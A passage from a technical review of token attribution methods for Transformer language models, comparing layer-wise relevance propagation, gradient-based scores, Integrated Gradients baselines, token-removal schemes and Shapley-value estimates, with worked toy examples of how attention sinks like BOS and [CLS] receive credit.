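| Position relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

PA-LRP does best in every column, by a modest margin. The gain seems to depend heavily on collecting positive relevance separately in each layer, since without this step (last row) the method does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. Testing AttnLRP with the same step added would be a useful comparison.

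Results for other models are similar or less clear. For Llama 3 8B, strength when adding tokens rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and only from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. For the much smaller TinyLlama, the paper reports that PA-LRP reduced the error when adding tokens by 51%, but its table lists that reduction for position relevance alone and 39% for the full method.

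Position relevance alone comes close to AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that earlier methods overlooked an important signal. Equal splitting is a simpler explanation, because it always gives a rotation as much relevance as the query or key it rotates, even if the angle is zero. A token's "position" score therefore reflects how much its queries and keys mattered, including their content, and cannot show whether moving the token would have changed the model's behavior.

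PA-LRP also assigns no relevance to the causal mask, which stops each position in a decoder from attending to later ones and helps make the first token an attention sink. A PA-LRP score for BOS would therefore omit one of the main ways its position affects the prediction.

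## What do gradients say about a token's importance?

Layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to taking the gradient of an altered network. Older methods differentiate the unaltered network, so they need no special rules for attention or normalisation, only the software that computes gradients during training.

### Three scores from one derivative

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and f the logit to explain. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ has one number for each entry of the embedding, the rate at which f changes with that entry. The plain gradient score is the length of this vector:

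gradient score of token i = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

The gradient norm measures local sensitivity, or how much the logit would change if the token's embedding moved a tiny distance in the most effective direction. It has no sign. A tiny move also does not turn one word into another, so the norm describes how the logit responds to inputs that no text can produce.

Gradient times input, the score that LRP modifies, has the formula

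score of token i = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

In a linear model this is exactly what the token contributes. In any other model it estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same, but the slope usually changes along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though the output is 1 only because of x. This problem is called saturation.

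Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

score of token i = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢₖ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average of gradients at steps along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. Because of completeness, the scores add up to the difference f(x) − f(x′) rather than to the output f(x).

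Other paths from baseline to input also have this property, but they generally give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. The straight line corresponds to Aumann–Shapley pricing, a rule from economics for sharing a project's cost among its users.

The simpler scores can still rank words usefully. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, removed words from reviews and tweets in order of their scores. Accuracy fell about as fast with the plain gradient and gradient times input as with LRP, while a method that traces attention weights did little better than random removal. The gradient scores were also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 between two BERT models fine-tuned from different random starting points. But Wu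 and Ong used the lengths of the gradient vectors, so their test does not measure whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

### A product of two inputs

The function f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6, shows how far the methods can differ.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
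| Integrated Gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

For the product x₁x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁. With inputs of 2 and 3, gradient times input therefore assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which is twice the output. Each factor gets full credit, as it would under leave-one-out.

On the line from (0, 0), the inputs are 2α and 3α, so the gradients are 3α and 2α. Their averages are 1.5 and 1, and multiplying by the distances of 2 and 3 gives 3 and 3.

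On the line from the baseline (2, 0), x₁ does not change. Its gradient averages 1.5, but this is multiplied by a distance of zero, so x₁ scores zero. The gradient for x₂ is always 2, so x₂ scores 2 × 3 = 6. The scores add up correctly, but doubling x₁ would double the output even though its score is zero. Integrated Gradients can therefore give an input a score of zero just because its value is the same as in the baseline.

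### Should the baseline keep the special tokens?

If the baseline leaves [CLS], [SEP] or BOS in place, that token's score is zero by construction, like the score of x₁ above. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) deliberately use such a baseline in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. It keeps the start, separator and padding tokens and replaces everything else. They scored words with a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, that rates how goal-directed a text is.

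The toy review model shows what happens to the credit. Suppose that each token's attention score and value are proportional to its embedding, and that the query at the readout position is fixed. Replacing embeddings with zeros then gives these results:

| | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients, all three replaced | Integrated Gradients, BOS kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | −0.32 | −0.11 | 0 |
| "dull" | −0.10 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
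| "funny" | +0.58 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Logit at the baseline | | 0 | 0.09 |

The middle column adds up to 0.28 before rounding. With BOS kept, the baseline has a logit of 0.09, which comes entirely from BOS, and the words account for the remaining 0.19. This makes sense if you treat a sink's contribution as a constant.

With all three tokens replaced, the line starts at a point where the attention weights are equal. The sink forms along the way, through intermediate states that don't occur when the model processes a review. The attention on "dull" falls from a third to a twentieth along the line, and its score reflects the average, so the score is three times as large as when BOS is kept. BOS gets a negative score because its growth takes attention away from "funny".

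A real decoder could do worse, because a model trained with BOS always present can break down without it, as in Barbero and colleagues' experiment. If the line from the baseline to the input starts without BOS, the model may break down along part of it, and the gradients there count as much as those near the actual text.

Keeping the special tokens has a drawback too, because it can hide a real dependence on them. For example, the separator would get a score of zero in the two-layer model that averages the numbers after [SEP].

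### Zero, padding, mask or unknown token

The baseline also needs replacements for the ordinary words. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a vector of zeros for text and recommended checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) finds no clear pattern in its Integrated Gradients scores and suggests that zeros may not suit word embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average embedding, the unknown-word token and [MASK] as alternatives.

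The reason for using [MASK] as the baseline is that BERT has learned to treat it as a missing word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could be arbitrarily close to those of some words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also favors [MASK], but suggests that training does change the padding embedding. In its tests, the output was 0.08 for a baseline of 50 [MASK] tokens and 0.69 for 50 padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so [MASK] isn't neutral in very short texts. An input made entirely of [MASK] tokens is also unusual for BERT, which was trained with only a small share of tokens hidden.

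*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a stronger case for starting from [MASK]. Its model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens at any position, so heavily masked texts are normal input for it. The paper notes that ordinary left-to-right models have no mask token, and that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. It also describes the line from [MASK] to a word as a path of states that the model was trained on. This seems overstated, because training covers only the two ends of the line, not the blends between them.

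*Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (Bartička, 2023) measured how much the choice matters, using film reviews with sentiment annotations for individual words. The table shows how often the top-scoring token was also the top one in the annotations. The "neutral text" is an artificial input that the model rates as about 50% positive.

| Baseline | BERT-base | BERT-medium | BERT-small | BERT-mini |
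|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.293 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.416 |
| Padding | 0.255 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.407 |
| Average embedding | 0.186 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.365 |
| Neutral text | 0.104 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.292 |
| Random scores | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.065 |

For BERT-base, changing the baseline cuts the result by almost two thirds. The neutral text does worst for all four models, even though it comes closest to following the advice to start from an undecided prediction. This is perhaps because it consists of particular words, so the scores depend on how each word differs from the one it replaces. The lead of zeros over padding is less certain because, for BERT-base, the padding result varied between training runs by more than the gap between the two baselines.

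On Czech news articles, the differences were much smaller, and padding worked best for two of three models. Bartička did not try [MASK] or the unknown-word token with Integrated Gradients. With KernelSHAP, which replaces tokens outright, the unknown-word token was sometimes the best choice on film reviews and always the worst on Czech news. All these tests discard the scores of [CLS] and [SEP] before ranking, and they measure agreement with human annotations rather than faithfulness.

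Other researchers have changed the path instead. Discretized Integrated Gradients moves through points close to real words, but according to Aghababaei and colleagues, it brings no consistent improvement on RoBERTa and takes much more computation. Sequential Integrated Gradients replaces one word at a time with [MASK] and keeps the others fixed. This avoids texts made up entirely of blends, but if only one word moves, its scores must add up to the model's output with the word minus the output with [MASK] in its place. With enough steps, the method therefore gives the leave-one-out score, which can be computed from two runs of the model without gradients. On x₁x₂, with zeros as the replacement, it would return 6 and 6.

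### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Gradients can also be taken with respect to the attention weights. In the toy model, the derivative of the logit with respect to a token's attention weight is the effect of its value, which is 0.1 for BOS, −2 for "dull" and 2 for "funny". Multiplying each derivative by the token's attention weight recovers the contributions of 0.08, −0.10 and 0.30. BOS has most of the attention but a small gradient, so its score is small.

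Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies this to every head and layer of a BERT model. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies by the attention weights and averages:

score of token j = average over layers, heads and positions i of αᵢⱼ × max(0, ∂f/∂αᵢⱼ)

Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients, which suits [SEP], where Clark and colleagues found large weights with very small gradients. For example, a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.009, less than the 0.025 from a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.5. But like CP-LRP, Grad-SAM doesn't account for how attention to BOS reduces attention to the words.

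Clipping negative values to zero removes "dull", so the scores cannot show that the review contained evidence against the prediction. Clipping can also give a positive score to a word with no net effect. If a word raises the logit by 0.3 through one head and lowers it by 0.3 through another, the average across the two heads after clipping is 0.15 instead of zero.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, combines the gradient with LRP. For each layer it computes

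Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ R)

where ∇A holds the gradients of the attention weights, R holds the relevance that a version of LRP assigns to those weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. It then multiplies these matrices across layers, as in rollout, and takes the row for [CLS]. Finally it drops the special tokens, so whatever credit they received disappears from the result.

In the toy model, using R instead of the attention weight makes "dull" appear to support "positive". The relevance of the three weights is 0.14, −0.18 and 0.54, half of each token's share of the logit. Multiplying by the gradients gives 0.01 for BOS, 0.36 for "dull" and 1.07 for "funny". Both factors are negative for "dull", so their product is positive and clipping does not remove it. In a real head, with many value entries, the signs of the relevance and the gradient need not match. GAE, a later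 method from the same group, avoids the problem by using the attention weight in place of R.

The method still did well in tests. On an image classifier, Chefer and colleagues masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw attention 24.0. Replacing the gradient with the attention weight raised the score only to 18.2, and using only the last layer raised it to 18.0, so neither the gradient nor the multiplication across layers explains most of the gain.

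Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, keep the negative values. For each layer they multiply a position's vector h by its own gradient, and weight the result by attention:

score of token i = Σ over layers of [average attention weight of i × (hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ)]

The model classified "I do not like this movie" as negative, and AttCAT gave "not" a score of +0.72, "like" −0.37, and both [CLS] and [SEP] 0.00. The zero for [CLS] is surprising because the classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector. That score may come from saturation or rescaling rather than a lack of influence. AttCAT also attributes each position's vector to the token that was originally there, even in late layers, where the vector mixes information from different tokens. And because it adds up scores from every layer, it can count the same contribution many times.

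In a deletion test on BERT, Qiang and colleagues reported these AOPC values, where higher is better:

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Duplicate questions (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.298 | 0.143 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.331 | 0.139 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.351 | 0.310 | 0.143 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.354 | 0.421 | 0.145 |
| AttCAT without attention weights | 0.352 | 0.406 | 0.134 |
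| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.528 | 0.139 |

AttCAT's advantage is large on long reviews, small on short ones and absent on the question pairs, where all the methods perform similarly. Without the attention weights, AttCAT does about as well as Chefer and colleagues' method on film reviews. The weights therefore add useful information here, although they rank tokens poorly on their own.

### Integrated Gradients at every layer

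Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine several of these ideas in context-aware layer-wise Integrated Gradients, or CA-LIG. The method computes Integrated Gradients for the vectors entering each layer, using a baseline of all zeros, and sums each token's entries to get one relevance value per token. It rescales these values, multiplies them by the gradients of that layer's attention weights, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix. It then normalises the rows and multiplies the matrices across layers.

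The signs of the resulting scores are hard to trust, though Mersha and Kalita present them as evidence for and against a class. A negative relevance times a negative gradient is positive, as with "dull" above, and so is the product of two negative entries from successive layers. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness within each layer, but the scores no longer satisfy it after these multiplications.

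One motive for CA-LIG is that plain Integrated Gradients attributed too much importance to [CLS] in the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing", while CA-LIG concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing". But that version of Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros for every token, including [CLS]. Leaving [CLS] in the baseline, as Aghababaei and colleagues do, would have reduced its score to zero without a new method.

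On film reviews, CA-LIG matched the words people had marked better than rollout, LRP, gradient times input and plain Integrated Gradients did. That comparison did not include Chefer and colleagues' method, which CA-LIG beat by a modest margin in a test on images. Deleting the most relevant patches first gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.215 for CA-LIG, 0.237 for Chefer and colleagues' method and 0.346 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes for a 12-layer model with 50 steps, and Mersha and Kalita have not tried it on decoders.

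### Grad-ELLM

Most of these methods were built for encoders. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed Grad-ELLM for decoders such as Llama. Let o be the output of an attention block at the position that predicts the next token, and vᵢ the value vector of token i. The score in that layer is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (∂f/∂o · vᵢ))

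If λᵢ is the attention weight, this gives 0.08, 0 and 0.30, which are the toy model's contributions with the negative one set to 0. But Huang and Chan consider the softmax too peaked, so they instead rescale the query-key scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The toy model's scores of 2.77, 0 and 1.10 become 1, 0 and 0.40, and H becomes 0.10 for BOS, 0 for "dull" and 0.79 for "funny". The share of BOS falls from 21% to 11% because the softmax had exaggerated its lead. The rescaling also gives zero to the token that matches the query least, whatever its value vector contains.

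Grad-ELLM is fast. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input and 6.45 for Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan tested it on five datasets with two measures of their own, one based on removing high-scoring tokens and one on keeping them. These are the averages, where higher is better:

| Method | Llama, removing | Llama, keeping | Mistral, removing | Mistral, keeping |
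|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |
| Raw attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |

Grad-ELLM has the best average for removal on both models, but the lead is fragile. On Llama, it depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions, where all the numbers are several times larger than on the other datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and raw attention 0.57. On Mistral, random scores come within 0.021 of Grad-ELLM's average. Huang and Chan also chose the best-scoring number of layers for each dataset and model, and they ran Integrated Gradients with only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

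## What do removing tokens and averaging over coalitions reveal?

A gradient describes how the logit responds to small changes in an embedding. Removing a token and rerunning the model measures an actual change in the output and requires no access to the model's weights. But a Transformer has no built-in way to represent an absent token, so anyone who removes one has to decide what input the model receives instead.

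### Ways to remove a token

| Method | What the model reads | Effect on positions | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The text without the token | Later tokens move up | May leave an ungrammatical text |
| Mask token | [MASK] in the token's place | None | Adds a special token, which most decoders lack |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's embedding | None | No real token has this embedding |
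| Attention mask | The same text, but no position can attend to the token | Leaves a gap | Attention shifts to the remaining tokens |
| Averaging | Many versions of the text, each with a different token in the gap | None | Needs many runs |

An attention mask that hides a token has to apply in every layer. Otherwise another position could pick up the token's content in the first layer and pass it on in the second. Some of these methods make special tokens more prominent. After most of a review is deleted, much of the remaining input is [CLS] and [SEP], whereas masking most of it leaves an input made up largely of [MASK]. Deleting or masking BOS in a decoder creates a different problem, because the first remaining word may become the new attention sink.

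*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared the five methods on BERT and the related RoBERTa. The study removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell, treating a small fall as a sign that the altered texts were still fairly familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least with attention masks and [MASK]. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse than [MASK] for BERT on film reviews, and deletion was up to 5 points worse than an attention mask for RoBERTa. Averaging was often more than 10 points behind the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity, since removing information thoroughly should also lower it.

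Unfamiliar texts matter because the model's output for them depends partly on chance in training. Hase and colleagues describe a BERT model that learns to classify single words. Replacing the word with [MASK] leaves only [MASK], which was not in the classifier's training data, so every word's score depends on an output that the data did not determine. They address this by also training the model on copies of the texts with most tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average, raised it on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

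Training with the added copies also made tokens look less important. On a set of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the tokens whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. The average drop was 56 points with ordinary training and 32 with the added copies, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs caused part of the original effect. However, this remedy requires retraining, so the scores describe a new model rather than the one already in use.

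### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, kept the classifier as it was and made the altered texts more natural. Their example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Their method instead averages over the tokens *w* that could fill the gap:

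p(positive | comma removed) = Σ_w p(positive | text with *w*) × p(*w* | rest of the text)

BERT supplies the likelihood of each *w*. The probability of "positive" is 0.977 with "a" in the gap and 0.457 with "not", but "not" barely affects the average because BERT gives it a likelihood of only 0.002.

Across 500 reviews, words that people had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method, which replaces tokens with samples from BERT, and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues also report a small advantage in a deletion test, but that test used the same kind of replacement, which favours this method.

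Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to decoders without a second model. A decoder predicts a token only from the text before it, so they use Bayes' rule to take account of the text after it:

p(*w* | rest of the prompt) ∝ p(*w* | text before) × p(text after | text before, *w*)

A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability given the full prompt and its average probability over all possible tokens in that position. The token is replaced rather than removed, so the prompt keeps its length. A negative score means that likely alternatives would, on average, have made the answer more probable. In one case, a small Llama model gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", and the word piece "age" had a negative score. The model preferred the piece "entence", and its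 answer became coherent when the prompt began with "Sentence", or even with "Passentence".

The method requires a great deal of computation because it sums over the whole vocabulary. With 128,000 possible tokens, a 30-token prompt needs almost 4 million variants. Shilpika and colleagues tested only seven prompts, on which the method usually performed better than five others or close to them. They suggest restricting the sum to the most probable tokens.

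Averaging over likely replacements also differs from deletion in that a predictable word can score close to zero even when the answer depends on it. Suppose the rest of the prompt makes a word 99% certain, and the answer has a probability of 0.5 with that word and zero with any other. The average is 0.495, so the word's score is log(0.5/0.495), or about 0.01. A turn delimiter that the template makes almost certain would score close to zero for the same reason. BOS cannot get a score because there is no earlier text from which to predict it.

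### What leave-one-out misses

Leave-one-out would mishandle redundant tokens even with a perfect way of removing them. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "funny" or "hilarious" and 0 otherwise. If the review contains both, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though the output depends entirely on them. Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when two causes are both necessary. A couple's child would not exist if either parent were removed, so each parent gets full credit.

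Redundancy is common in Transformers because attention averages value vectors. If a head attends only to two copies of "funny" with the same value vector, its output is that vector, and removing one copy doesn't change the output. This helps explain why leave-one-out performs poorly on long film reviews.

Leave-one-out can also be slow on a long prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates it with less computation, for example by using a smaller model as a stand-in, although smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores. Speeding up leave-one-out does not help it detect redundant words, because that requires removing tokens in groups.

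### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does this for every possible group. Let N be the set of all n tokens, and let the payoff v(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in coalition S are present. The score of token i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i when all tokens join in a random order. The second is i's marginal contribution to S. In the example above, "funny" adds 1 if it joins before "hilarious" and nothing if it joins after, so each word scores ½. The parents also score ½ each, since the child appears only when the second parent joins. The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly in both cases, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether two tokens are interchangeable or both necessary.

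Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition |
| Symmetry | Two tokens that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores |
| Null player | A token that never changes the payoff gets zero |
| Additivity | If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each token's score is the sum of its two scores |

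Efficiency is the game-theoretic name for conservation. Additivity is useful in the key and cabinets example because a token's score for the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" equals its score for "are" minus its score for "is". Additivity does not require the model itself to be additive. The null player axiom rarely applies to an attention sink, because even a BOS token with a zero value vector would take attention away from the words and change the payoff.

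### The toy review as a game

In the toy review, the attention weights of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 are in the ratio 16:1:3. When an attention mask removes tokens, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 but keep their ratio. If only BOS and "dull" remain, their weights become 16/17 and 1/17, and the logit is 16/17 × 0.1 − 1/17 × 2 ≈ −0.02.

| Tokens present | Attention weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
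| None | | 0 |
| BOS | 1 | 0.10 |
| "dull" | 1 | −2.00 |
| "funny" | 1 | 2.00 |
| BOS, "dull" | 0.94, 0.06 | −0.02 |
| BOS, "funny" | 0.84, 0.16 | 0.40 |
| "dull", "funny" | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.28 |

The three tokens can join in six orders. BOS adds 0.10 in the two orders where it comes first and subtracts 0.72 in the two where it comes last. In the other two, it draws attention away from the word already present, so it adds 1.98 after the strongly negative "dull" and subtracts 1.60 after "funny". The average of these six changes is −0.14.

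One can also keep BOS in place and treat only the two words as players. The words can then be added in two orders, both starting from the logit for BOS alone.

| | Direct contribution | Leave-one-out | Shapley, BOS a player | Shapley, BOS always present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | +0.08 | −0.72 | −0.14 | |
| "dull" | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.89 | −0.12 |
| "funny" | +0.30 | +0.30 | +1.32 | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.28 | −0.54 | +0.28 | +0.18 |

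(The third column adds up to 0.28 before rounding.) The choice of players changes the total because it changes the starting point. If BOS is a player, the scores sum to the whole logit of 0.28, but if it is always present, they sum to only the 0.18 that the words add to BOS's 0.10.

The shares change much more, from −0.89 to −0.12 for "dull" and from 1.32 to 0.30 for "funny". The shares that are larger in magnitude come mostly from coalitions where a word appears without a sink and receives far more attention than it does in the full review.

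Making BOS a player also requires a payoff for the empty coalition. A softmax over no tokens is undefined, so the zero in the table is arbitrary. Using a payoff of c instead would lower each of the three Shapley values by c/3. Keeping BOS in every coalition avoids the problem.

In a real decoder, coalitions without BOS may also be inputs the model was never trained on, like those that made Barbero and colleagues' small model break down. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), leaving out BOS raised the perplexity of every Gemma model tested. The massive activations disappeared in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, and shrank in three Gemma 3 models. If BOS is a player, half of all coalitions lack it, so Shapley values for such a model would largely reflect how it breaks down without BOS.

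This does not apply to every decoder. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that developers of open models differ on whether to use BOS in pre-training, and its own models did about equally well on benchmarks with and without it. But in a model trained without BOS, removing the first word usually makes the next word the sink, so the first word's Shapley value combines the effect of its meaning with the effect of moving the sink.

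### Why one score per token fits attention badly

Efficiency guarantees that Shapley values add up correctly for the full text, but it doesn't guarantee this for smaller coalitions. In the game with BOS as a player, the scores of "dull" and "funny" add up to 0.42, while the model's logit for the two words together is 1.00. The scores of BOS and "funny" add up to 1.17, while the logit for that pair is 0.40.

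In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and sums the weights. If "perfect" has a weight of 1, each additional "perfect" raises the output by 1. But in a Transformer that reads only copies of "perfect", every value vector in the first layer is the same and the attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted average of the vectors is the same for one copy or ten. The output of every later layer is then also the same. They conclude that a Transformer cannot represent an additive model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output.

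The proof leaves out position information, which would let a model count the copies. Leemann and colleagues reply that the model would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which no network of reasonable size could learn. They also trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule. When the texts were just "perfect" repeated a varying number of times, the models' outputs stayed almost constant.

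A sink reduces the problem considerably. When BOS comes first in the toy model, the logits for one, two and three copies of "funny" are 0.40, 0.62 and 0.78, so each copy raises the logit, though by less than the one before. If BOS is always present, the additive prediction is nearly exact. Adding the score of "dull" or "funny" to the 0.10 from BOS gives −0.02 or 0.40, which matches the table. BOS receives so much of the attention that removing one word hardly changes the weight of the other, which is also why leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree for both words when BOS stays in place.

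Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token with two numbers, a value v and an importance s. Their model, SLALOM, predicts

logit = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The toy model has exactly this form, with v = 0.1 and s = 2.77 for BOS. In principle, five runs are enough to recover all its numbers, because running each token alone gives its value and running two pairs gives the relative importances. Real models fit the formula only approximately, so Leemann and colleagues estimate the numbers from many short or partly deleted texts. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

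They also combine the two numbers into a single score, v × exp(s), which ranks tokens by direct contribution. They derive this score as the slope of the logit as a token fades out, but differentiating their formula gives αᵢ × (vᵢ − logit), because fading out one token increases the weights of the others. For BOS, this slope is −0.14, while the direct contribution is +0.08. Using two numbers does not always improve the ranking. In a deletion test on film reviews, the combined score tied with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, for the best average result. Additive scores can therefore rank tokens usefully even when they predict the effects of removal poorly.

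### Estimating Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values for n tokens requires 2ⁿ payoffs. That is 8 for the toy review, about a million for 20 tokens, and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 patches that a vision Transformer typically divides an image into.

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by adding the tokens one at a time in a random order, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging each token's changes over many orders. For the order "dull", "funny", BOS, the logit goes from 0 to −2.00, 1.00 and then 0.28, so the changes are −2.00, +3.00 and −0.72. The changes always add up to the full logit, but estimates from a few orders can be far from the averages over all orders.

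KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores whose sums best match the payoffs, minimising

Σ over S of w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i in S} φᵢ]²

while requiring all the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten tokens, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five only about 0.0014. Over all coalitions, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. The Shapley value is thus the best additive fit by this measure, even when no additive fit is good. In practice one samples the coalitions, and for vision Transformers KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 runs to settle.

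Covert, Kim and Lee, in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, moved this computation into training. They trained a second Transformer to output scores for all patches in a single run, using KernelSHAP's objective on random coalitions from many images. This doesn't require exact Shapley values as training examples. The class token, the image model's equivalent of [CLS], is always present and is not a player. They fine-tuned the classifier on partly hidden images, then used attention masks to remove patches. Training took about 19 hours for photographs and 60 for X-rays, and the scores were about as accurate as those from 120,000 runs of KernelSHAP.

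The table gives their deletion results and the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of removing patches. For deletion, a lower area under the probability curve is better.

| Method | Photographs, deletion | X-rays, deletion | Photographs, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.847 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.930 | 0.796 | 0.403 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.140 |
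| Rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.705 |
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.711 |

Leave-one-out does little better than random deletion on photographs, probably because a single patch rarely matters when its neighbours show the same object. The comparison somewhat favours the learned scores, since the test removes patches the same way training did. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on the masked images, several other methods did better in the deletion test. They attribute this to the shape of the masked area, which can reveal what the object was.

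A different shortcut is to choose a payoff that is easy to compute. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores the tokens of a prompt by how well they predict a token of the answer. It stores each prompt token with a vector for the text before it, then finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the text before the answer token. The payoff is 1 if a weighted vote among the closest tokens in the coalition picks the right answer token, and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, the time to compute exact Shapley values grows only with the square of the number of tokens. But the language model never runs on a shortened prompt, so the scores explain the vote and not necessarily the model. For example, a number in the prompt that matches the answer can get a high score even if the model answered from memory.

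### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes text from the model's own prompt, usually whole sentences rather than single tokens. It keeps the question, deletes random sets of sentences from the document and measures the probability p of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear model to log(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike p, can take any value. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

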